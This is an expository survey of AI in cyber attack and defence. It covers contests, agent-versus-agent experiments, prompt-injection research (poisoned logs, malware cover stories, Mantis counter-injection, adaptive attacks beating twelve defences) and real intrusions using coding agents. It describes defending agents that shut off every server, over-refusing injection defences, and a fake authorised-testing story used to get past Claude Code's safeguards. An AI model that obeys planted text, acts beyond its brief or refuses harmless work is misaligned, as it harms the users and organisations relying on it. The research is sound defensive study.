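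Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said on the day of the final that it had proved that "machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible" (DARPA, 2016). The contest supports that claim for small programs on a simplified system. It also showed that a machine could patch quickly and still lose points by patching the wrong program or by breaking a program with its patch.

The next day Mayhem entered the DEF CON Capture the Flag contest against 14 teams of human experts. Walker had said that any result but last place would be shocking, and Mayhem came last. LegitBS (2016), the contest's organiser, gave it 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at several times during the game.

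### From toy programs to real code

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, moved to real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. The competing systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, again without human help. By Ghanem's account, the finalists found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

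This was a large step from programs with seven basic functions to code that people use. But the systems in this contest did not attack each other, so the results give little evidence of how well their patches would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Who gains more from AI?

Finding flaws cheaply helps both attackers and defenders, since attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders would patch. Researchers use the term "offence–defence balance" for whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more.

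Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents favour attackers because they lower the cost of an attack. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers either concentrated on valuable targets or used the same simple attack on everyone. A small company with unusual software was fairly safe because attackers didn't think it was worth the effort. Suppose an attack tailored to such a company succeeds once in 100 attempts and brings in $5,000. If each attempt takes $500 of an expert's time, 100 attempts cost $50,000 and the attacker loses $45,000. If an agent makes each attempt for $5, 100 attempts cost $500 and the attacker makes $4,500.

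Zhuo and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Potter and colleagues also expected attackers to benefit more. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarises further arguments for this view. Patches take a long time to reach places such as hospitals, while an attacker can use a new method at once. Defenders also have to keep services running, whereas an attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

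Defenders also have advantages. They can run the same agents on their own code before releasing it, with full access to the source, and one patch can protect every customer. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed the arguments for each side in 2025 and expected AI to strengthen some and weaken others. He concluded that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about which side AI favors.

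Much of the disagreement is about how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that AI finds. If agents find a thousand flaws and owners take months to install the patches, attackers may benefit more than defenders from those discoveries. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build attacking agents, confine them to closely monitored practice networks, and use them to predict which flaws attackers will target.

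### Twenty-three matches of 15 minutes

Balassone and colleagues tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending by setting them against each other on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical copies of a vulnerable Linux machine. Each team ran one attacking and one defending agent, all based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its team's machine, while the attacker knew only the network address of the other team's machine. The platform checked whether services kept working and ended each match after 15 minutes.

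With two teams per match, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| What counted as success | Teams out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and its services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It patched a flaw, its services stayed fully available and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

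Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost some availability, compared with 7 of the 21 that patched nothing. With so few teams, the difference could be chance. The patch itself did not always cause the loss, because defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

Availability also decided 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner. In those 10, both teams had the same number of attack points, and the team that had kept its services running better won. The other 12 matches ended in a draw, usually because neither team had captured anything or interrupted a service.

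Intruders got into 13 of the 46 machines (28.3%), and the other 33 (72%) had no intruder. Most of those 33 did not count as complete defences because the defender had patched nothing or had lost some availability, so the rate of complete defence was only 15.2%. Comparing 28.3% with 15.2% therefore understates how well the defenders kept intruders out, though it is a fairer measure of how often they defended a machine completely.

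Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two true rates were equal. For 25 patches against 13 break-ins, p is 0.019, so chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 50 experiments. When services also had to stay up, the comparison was 11 against 13 (p = 0.81), and for complete defence it was 7 against 13 (p = 0.21). Researchers usually treat a gap as real only if p is below 0.05, and the last two comparisons were well above that threshold.

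Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but a sample this small could miss a real difference. For complete defence, their 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-percentage-point lead for the defenders to a 29.7-point lead for the attackers. The true figure may also lie outside that range, because the two teams in a match faced the same machine. Its difficulty affected both, so the 46 results provide less information than 46 independent ones would.

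The time limit probably helped the defenders. A defender can remove a flaw in one step, but an attacker has to find the flaw, exploit it, explore the machine and then gain further rights. Of the 13 attackers that got in, 6 captured the first secret file on the machine and only 1 gained full control. A real intruder may have days to complete these steps. Human operators also sometimes redirected the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous.

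The experiment does not test Zhuo and colleagues' argument about cost, because each match had one attacker for each defender, and they are concerned about attackers who can afford to try thousands of targets. Its low cost does give their argument some support, though. The models cost $194 for all 23 matches, or a little over $4 per team for an attacking and a defending agent together.

### Defending a whole network

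Several of the same researchers gave the agents larger networks and more time in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026. The attacker used a newer and stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the simplest tests, it had an hour to capture a secret file from each machine in networks of 6 and 30 machines. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller one that organisations can run on their own computers.

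| Defence | Files captured out of 6 | Files captured out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

In the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but this achieved little because the attacker got in through another server with the same flaw.

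The defending agents got perfect scores on the larger network by blocking incoming connections on every machine before the attacker could establish itself. This left all 30 servers unreachable, and a business that did the same would have shut out its customers along with the intruder. The hour-long tests counted only captured files, so they did not penalize the loss of service. Under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula, a server nobody can reach has an availability of zero and earns no points.

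### New passwords in the logs

A longer test took place on a copy of a technology company's network. With nobody defending the network, the attacking agent took 4 hours and 11 minutes to take control of 11 of the 13 machines it found. It relied throughout on default or reused credentials and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws.

The researchers then repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides. The defender received a plan of the network, administrator credentials for every machine and a 30-minute head start. It changed all the passwords in the company's central directory, which controls who may log in to its Windows machines. It also removed one user's administrator rights and blocked the attacker's address after detecting thousands of password guesses.

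But the defender left the factory credentials on the monitoring system, which collected records of activity across the network. The attacker logged in with them, searched the records and found the commands the defender had used to change the passwords, including an administrator's new password in readable form. About four and a half hours into the exercise, the attacker used that password to copy the protected password data of every account in the directory. It took control of machines through a second tool, which security staff use to run commands remotely and which also still had its factory credentials.

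With a defender, the compromise took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and reached 6 machines instead of 11. The delay would give a human team more time to step in, but the attacker had the company's password data long before the end, so most of the extra time came after the most damaging loss. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because in another run without a defender the attacker also took only 6 machines, as some workstations had crashed.

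A run with alias2-mini as the defender suggests that changing passwords was still useful. The smaller model noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malware that the larger model had left alone. But it did not change any directory passwords or the monitoring system's factory credentials. In the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine by turning off password logins before setting up another way in. The attacker took 11 machines in 4 hours and 45 minutes, almost the same result as with no defender.

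The attacker found another source of credentials during development, when both agents worked from the same computer. It read the administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. A real organisation would also need to protect its defending agent's instructions and records, because the agent needs powerful credentials to do its work.

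### The network that held

The defender did much better in a military exercise built around two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines between them. Opus 4.6 used its head start to remove malware that the designers had planted and to add 17 firewall rules. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. For the next six hours the attacker tried to disguise its address and find other routes in, but took over no machines.

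Without a defender, the attacker eventually took over the whole network, but this took about 48 hours over five sessions, so the contrast looks greater than it was. The first session lasted a little over four hours and captured only three machines, all firewalls. The defended run, in which the attacker captured no machines, ended after less than seven hours, so the fairest comparison is with the handful captured in a similar time without a defender. The attacker might have got further against the defender with another 40 hours.

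The researchers told the attacker to be stealthy, but its network scans and password guesses set off thousands of alerts. They acknowledge that this probably makes detection look easier than it would be against a careful intruder. They ran each combination of defender and network only once in these longer tests, although the same model can make different choices each time. Alias Robotics, the company behind both studies, sells AI security tools and developed the agent software and the smaller model they tested, so it has an interest in showing that AI defenders work.

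The smaller model also lost no machines in the military exercise, even though its defence was badly misdirected and it never detected the attack. It put firewall rules on its own computer instead of on the network's firewalls. It monitored the internal network while the attacker was working on the outer one, and looked for Windows techniques while the attacker used Linux tools. The four-and-a-half-hour attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

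## Hidden instructions in the text that language models read, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested programs that answered questions about a paragraph of text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the right answer. One question asked for the name of a quarterback in a particular Super Bowl, and the added sentence named a different man in an invented game. Across 16 published systems, the average score fell from 75 to 36 out of 100.

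Jia and Liang's sentences were readable English, unlike the changes made by gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, which people could hardly see. The sentences contained no instructions because the programs under attack could only pick an answer out of the paragraph. Language models can also follow instructions, so a sentence planted in a document can change what the software does as well as what it answers.

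### One stream of text

An application built on a language model usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each new token from everything before it. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than text from a web page. But this is only a learned tendency, and no separate component checks where an instruction came from, so the model may follow text in a document that looks like an instruction.

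McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recounts that the security company Preamble found the weakness in 2022 and called it command injection. The programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the name that stuck, "prompt injection". The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous because it leads defenders to expect a similar fix. Current models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so the centre warns that some risk may always remain.

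In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker can manipulate a model without talking to it, by leaving instructions in a web page or an email that somebody's assistant later reads. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection like this, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get around the model's rules.

McHugh describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email. The email repeated its instructions under many topic headings, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. The attacker needed no stolen password because Copilot already had access to the data.

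### Attackers write part of every log

To reach an ordinary AI office assistant, an attacker has to get it to read a document. A security team's model is easier to reach because the team collects whatever attackers send. A web server logs the address a visitor requests and the browser description sent with the request, and a failed login leaves the attempted user name in the log. The visitor chooses all of this text, so a single request can contain both an attack and a message to the model that will later examine it.

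Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well instructions hidden in log entries work on a language model. They asked the model to classify artificial log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They combined these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four ways of setting up the model, which made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones.

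In the least protected set-up, the model received the logs with only a short description of its job. The next set-up put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. Another also removed suspicious phrases. On average, the attacker succeeded least often when the set-up used the tags and the warning and limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the planted text worked, first without protection and then with fixed answers.

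| Planted text | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to disregard earlier instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| A false claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| A forged end to the log, followed by a verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| An order made to look like encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages include two kinds of text that almost never worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. For the other two, the rate fell from about 50% to 24%. The best set-up also depended on the attack. Tags and a warning alone cut the success rate of false-authority attacks in classification tasks to 15%, less than half the rate with fixed answers.

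Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than calling it harmless. A program that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. The logs were artificial, and the attacker could not revise a message after seeing it fail. The ranking of the attacks is also likely to differ between models. A simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had calibrated on earlier research predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of malicious logs from the unprotected classifier, but none of them worked on the real model.

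The alert-sorting model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed many alerts that showed real attacks, even without planted text. If an intrusion causes only one alert, an attacker who can influence such a model may only need it to close that one.

### Malware with a cover story

Analysts also use language models to examine suspicious programs. A whole program is usually too long for a model to read, so other software first extracts the parts that seem informative, such as readable text and the list of system functions the program uses. If the program is malware, its author wrote much of this material.

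In 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware sample, Skynet, containing an instruction for AI analysers to report it as harmless. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models Check Point tried recognised the instruction and did not follow it. One sample is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that somebody outside a laboratory had thought of the method.

Choi and colleagues added text that the computer never runs, presenting the malware as part of a security product, which would have legitimate reasons to monitor the keyboard or capture the screen. This approach was less direct because the text gave the model no orders. The suspicious features stayed visible, but the text supplied an innocent explanation for them.

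Before the change, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs malicious. Afterwards, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Direct orders planted in the same files changed none of its verdicts to benign. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the altered files benign, but they gave 71% and 43% of them, respectively, a verdict less serious than "malicious", which could move a file down an analyst's queue. The 35 files were selected using Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have given some of them less serious verdicts even before the change.

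The story worked better when it fit the program. Gemini classified the file as benign in 40% of cases with a vaguer claim that it was an academic sample, compared with 83% with a simple version of the security-product story. An adapted version of the story got a benign verdict for 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which looked like software for hijacking household devices.

When the model was warned that text inside a file may be false and that it must check any claim a file makes about itself, it classified 15 of 35 malware samples (43%) as benign, down from 29. The warning did not mention cover stories, so it had some general value. Choi and colleagues propose, but did not test, having ordinary software check what it can, such as whether the named company really signed the file, and show the model which claims it has confirmed.

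The cover story adds evidence of innocence without removing the evidence of guilt, like the video-game text that fooled Cylance's detector. A language model can sometimes treat the cover story itself as suspicious, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with some of the files.

### Turning injection on the attacker

Attacking agents have the same weakness, since they read text that their targets supply. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence that exploits this weakness. Mantis runs fake services with an obvious flaw alongside the real ones. When an agent exploits a fake service, Mantis adds an instruction to the reply, formatted so that a person would normally not see it on the screen. Waiting until the agent has broken in gives Mantis good evidence that the agent is hostile. It also makes the agent easier to steer, because the instruction looks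 like the last step of a successful attack.

In its passive form, Mantis sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, which wastes the attacker's time and money. In its active form, it gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

The main tests used three attacking agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines with very simple flaws. Without Mantis, the agents captured a machine's secret file in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped or took over the attacker in about 95%. The simple flaws made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find the real flaw before reaching the decoy. The tests compared Mantis only with no defence, so they do not show how much of the effect came from the planted instructions and how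 much from an attractive decoy.

The active form is risky to use outside a laboratory. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that it raises legal and ethical concerns. Entering someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, and having been attacked first is generally not an excuse. Mantis has one advantage over retaliation against a network address: the agent runs the command itself, so a forged address cannot send the counterattack to a bystander. However, the agent may be running on another victim's hijacked computer, or it may belong to a tester the company hired.

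An attacker can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, so the defender might gain control of only a disposable machine with nothing on it. The passive form avoids most of the legal problems and can still raise the attacker's costs if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

### Whether newer agents fall for it

The Mantis tests used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the strongest current ones. Related experiments suggest that newer agents are much harder to trap. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of fixed deception, including prompt injections, in the path of agents based on six newer models. On average, the deceptions affected fewer than 20% of the agents' first 20 steps.

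Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested an active counterattack on eight publicly available agents, each with two models. Their decoy claimed that visitors had to submit an access key, to get the agent to hand over its owner's key. It got a key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%). All nine came from two agents running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 revealed no keys in 18 runs, and often identified the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another agent could not have revealed its key even if its model had complied, because its attack tools ran in a sandbox without access to the key.

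The decoy also reduced successful attacks on the real target from 46 of 48 runs to 38. Each combination had only three runs, so the differences between individual agents are uncertain. A request for a key differs from Mantis's instructions, so the low rate does not prove that Mantis would fail.

The AgentSnare system adapts its decoys to an attacking agent, inventing new files and records as the agent explores and keeping them consistent with what the agent has already seen. In tests with four attacking models and 15 web applications, the decoys took up about half of the agents' actions. No agent exploited a real target in up to three tries, though some might have failed even without the decoys.

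Attackers can respond by telling their agents what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared agents that differed only in their instructions. Agents told the typical signs of common decoys identified 97% of them and mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Agents that were not told identified 19% of the decoys. They had collected nearly the same evidence but did not recognize it as a sign of deception, so tests against uninformed agents can overstate how well a decoy works.

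Some newer traps do not use injected instructions. *Optional Traps* (2026) used ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, which do not depend on how a particular model responds to prompts. No legitimate user has a reason to try the credential, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. In *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a decoy asked for a written explanation before releasing fake credentials. The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the writing and, where the agent gave it, the model's name. This helps defenders recognise the same kind of agent in later attacks without entering anybody's computer.

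### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried to protect models by changing the prompt, training the model and adding detectors. Many tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences against harder attacks. For most of the 12, developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the defences were for jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but the results for both were similar.

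In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed several texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested the changes. In another, the attacking model also learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. More than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand in an online competition.

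Two of the defences changed only the prompt. One marked off trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Some of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request did not stop these texts, because the attacker's task appeared to be part of that request.

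Training models on known attacks did no better. One trained model, Meta SecAlign, resisted 98% of fixed attacks but only 4% of adaptive ones. Attackers often got past trained models by imitating messages from the system's developer. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues had worked on images because it supplied fresh attacks during training, which these defences did not do.

Detectors scan the text separately and block it if it looks like an injection. The adaptive attack got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The successful text often looked like an ordinary company policy, so a detector strict enough to block it would also have blocked real policies.

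A defence called MELON ran the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless task. If the model tried to use the same tool in both runs, MELON flagged the outside text as the cause. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when it was designed without knowledge of this method. Using that knowledge to make the planted instructions apply only in the normal run raised the success rate to 95%.

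On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time. The tests gave attackers plenty of computing power and, when they were attacking detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who can send only a few messages to a private system would do worse. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The results show that the tested defences cannot be the only protection for an agent that can do serious harm.

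### Defences that refuse harmless text

A defence that blocks more attacks may also block more legitimate work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. One kind of protective training raised the rate at which a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused to answer the second question from 4% to 90%, but the trained model refused the first question only 6% of the time. The attacks in its training examples usually came near the end, so the model had learned to treat whatever came last as a likely attack.

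Single words had a similar effect. Adding one term common in attacks, such as an administrator's command, raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. Security staff would often meet this problem because they use such terms in their ordinary work. The models in this study were small and old, and newer training methods may have fewer of these side effects.

Detectors can disrupt legitimate use by raising false alarms. In tests of one agent reported in *CAITLYN* (2026), a detector cut successful attacks from 16.8% to 3.2% but flagged 57.7% of harmless cases. A language model acting as a judge stopped every attack in the same collection of tests and raised no false alarms. That result did not carry over to another collection, where the judge reduced successful attacks only from 33.3% to 24.2%.

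*AutoDojo* (2026) measured the same trade-off on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model than those in most of the earlier tests. Without any added defence, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The detector PIGuard stopped them all, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time even with PIGuard in place, more often than the fixed attacks had without it. That is still far below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported, but the two attacks were not equally strong.

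An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. In banking tasks with Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash, *AutoDojo*'s attack succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the exact action. An agent that has to choose its own next step has more reason to accept a suggestion from a document.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that defences which look for instructions inside data are based on a mistaken idea. An agent that handles someone's email has to act on requests in messages. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who sent it and what the user has agreed to, and the wording may reveal neither. On 8,400 emails, a widely used detector scored 0.59 at separating messages that claimed authority from neutral ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Honest emails often claim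 authority too, so even a detector that recognised such claims would need other information to decide which messages to block.

### Current models against teams of attacking agents

By autumn 2026 the strongest models had become very resistant to known attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks collected in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then tested whether a stronger attacker could still succeed.

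Teams of AI agents searched for successful texts in parallel. Each agent could test a text, read its score and see the target's response. The agents shared notes with their own team, and every team could see summaries of the others' notes and the best texts so far. The search stopped when one text succeeded completely or the agents ran out of attempts.

The test contained 100 scenarios in which the target model was using tools for a user, and the attacker planted text to make it use an unrelated tool with particular values. The extra action was usually harmless, such as adding an entry to a health record when the user had asked to book a tutor. An attack counted as successful only if the model called that tool with almost exactly those values.

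The teams reliably found texts that worked, even against models that had resisted the competition's attacks. Every target became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did particularly badly despite high scores on ordinary tests. They included Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

The harmless goals probably made the attacks easier, since a model may refuse to steal a password even after it has started to follow a planted instruction. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate resistance to injection from knowledge of what is dangerous. They also note that several harmless steps can add up to harm. Google's extra protections outside the model were switched off, so the results do not measure the risk for someone using a finished Google product. An attacker on a live service would also seldom get a score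 after every attempt.

However, a real attacker can practise on an open-weight model as freely as the teams in this test did. A company that uses such a model to read its logs should expect attackers to have practised on an identical copy, though not on the company's own prompts and filters.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Developers can limit the consequences even if a determined attacker can eventually mislead the model. *ARGUS* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One selects the tools the agent will need based on the user's request and blocks the rest. Another makes a plan before the agent reads any outside text and allows only actions that follow the plan.

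Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The plan is to read the invoice, take the amount and account number from it, and make one payment. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the agent doesn't forward it, because the plan has no step for sending email. The attacker can still put a false account number on the invoice. To stop that, the system needs another rule, such as paying only accounts the company has already approved.

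These restrictions make agents somewhat less flexible, because an agent often cannot know which tools it will need until it has read something. In the *CAITLYN* tests, limiting the agent's tools reduced successful attacks only from 16.8% to 11.6%, and it interfered with 21.6% of harmless cases. A list of permitted tools also does not stop an attack that misuses a tool the task needs.

When several agents work together, software can check where their messages come from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system in which each agent digitally signed its messages and set aside any unsigned ones it received. Successful injections between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but if an attacker has already misled that agent, its bad instructions will carry a valid signature.

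Limiting tools protects a security analyst's model less than a payment agent, because the model's main output is a judgement about text that attackers partly wrote, and it can call an attack harmless without using any tools. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to name the log fields that support a harmless verdict, and not letting it recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. A stricter rule would let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it, much as a monotonic malware classifier counts only signs of harm. Planted text could then waste analysts' time but could not hide an attack that another detector had found. However, the model could not close false alarms, which is what overloaded security teams most want it to do.

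## AI on both sides of real intrusions

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, for nearly every step of an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025), the attacker wrote a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then looked for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and sorted through stolen files. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The attacker stayed in charge, but over the next year other attackers left agents to work for hours without supervision.

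### From assistant to operator

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, by the company's estimate. Anthropic published no technical data that would let outsiders check the figure. The figure is also hard to interpret, because choosing the targets and deciding what to steal may take a person only a few minutes yet matter more than thousands of automated steps.

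In February 2026 Amazon reported that an attacker with few skills had used DeepSeek and Claude models to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries over 39 days. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* counts companies instead of firewalls in its headline, but one company can own several firewalls.

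The best evidence about unskilled attackers comes from a smaller case. The malware research group OALABS obtained the complete working folder of a man who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. The folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including his vague, misspelt requests and the commands the agents ran. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that he would paste in a list of addresses and ask for reconnaissance. Claude then found the exposed services, looked up known flaws and wrote the code to exploit them. There is no sign that he made any money. One machine he broke into had a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted.

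Outsiders can seldom separate the agent's contribution from the attacker's so clearly. In August 2026, Reuters described an extortion gang that used the AI programming tool Cursor while breaking into seven companies. The agent's messages survived, including one in which it rated an attack's chance of success as very high. Reuters still could not establish how much the agent had helped (Daily Maverick, 2026).

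### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

In October 2026 Reuters reported on a hacker who left almost all of the work to AI agents. The story, which NDTV also ran as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, was based on research by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. Fagerland could watch the agents at work because he had found about two dozen criminal installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet.

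The most active operator, a Chinese speaker, gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. Starting on September 25, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in four countries. They got into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. In one case they found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server.

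Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model time. If the estimate is right, the average cost was at most about $50 for each of the more than 100 companies breached, including the cost of failed attempts. Across all 1,200 sites, the cost was about $4 per site, and roughly one site in 12 was breached. The earlier example of a cheap attack on a small company assumed $5 per attempt and one success in 100, so this operator did considerably better.

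The figure excludes the cost of servers and the operator's own time. It also doesn't show that the campaign was profitable, because Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site that held only product support information. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. At $50 per break-in, however, an operator can afford to have many of them yield nothing valuable.

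Earlier tests had pointed to similar costs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI agents had completed difficult hacking challenges for under $50 in model fees in a joint study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular. The companies put the cost of having people do the same work at close to $100,000. That figure deserves more caution than the model fees, because the companies sell protection against such attacks, whereas anyone who runs the test can see the fees on the bill.

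A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them add up to about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. The agents finished in a few weeks because they ran around the clock and worked on many sites at once. But 23 hours of probing gives a defender most of a day to notice the attack.

### ARTEX

Another open-source tool, ARTEX, went from publication to widespread criminal use in about three months. A developer released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows testers to break into its systems to find weaknesses. The operator sets a goal and connects a language model, and the agents plan and carry out the steps. Attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The developer withdrew the code in October, but by then it had more than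 12,000 forks, which are copies that others can develop further.

On November 13 the FBI warned that some attackers using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The tool is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records.

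Spies also use AI, sometimes under human supervision. CrowdStrike found that a group it links to China had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person guiding its agents at key decisions.

Google's analysts reported in November that criminals and suspected spies were also using several similar tools. The server behind the automated patch-comparing framework they had found also held scripts for removing rival hackers' backdoors, much as Netsky had deleted rival worms in 2004. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October, hundreds of AI-written exploits that did not work appeared online, and human defenders lost time because experts had to check each one, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

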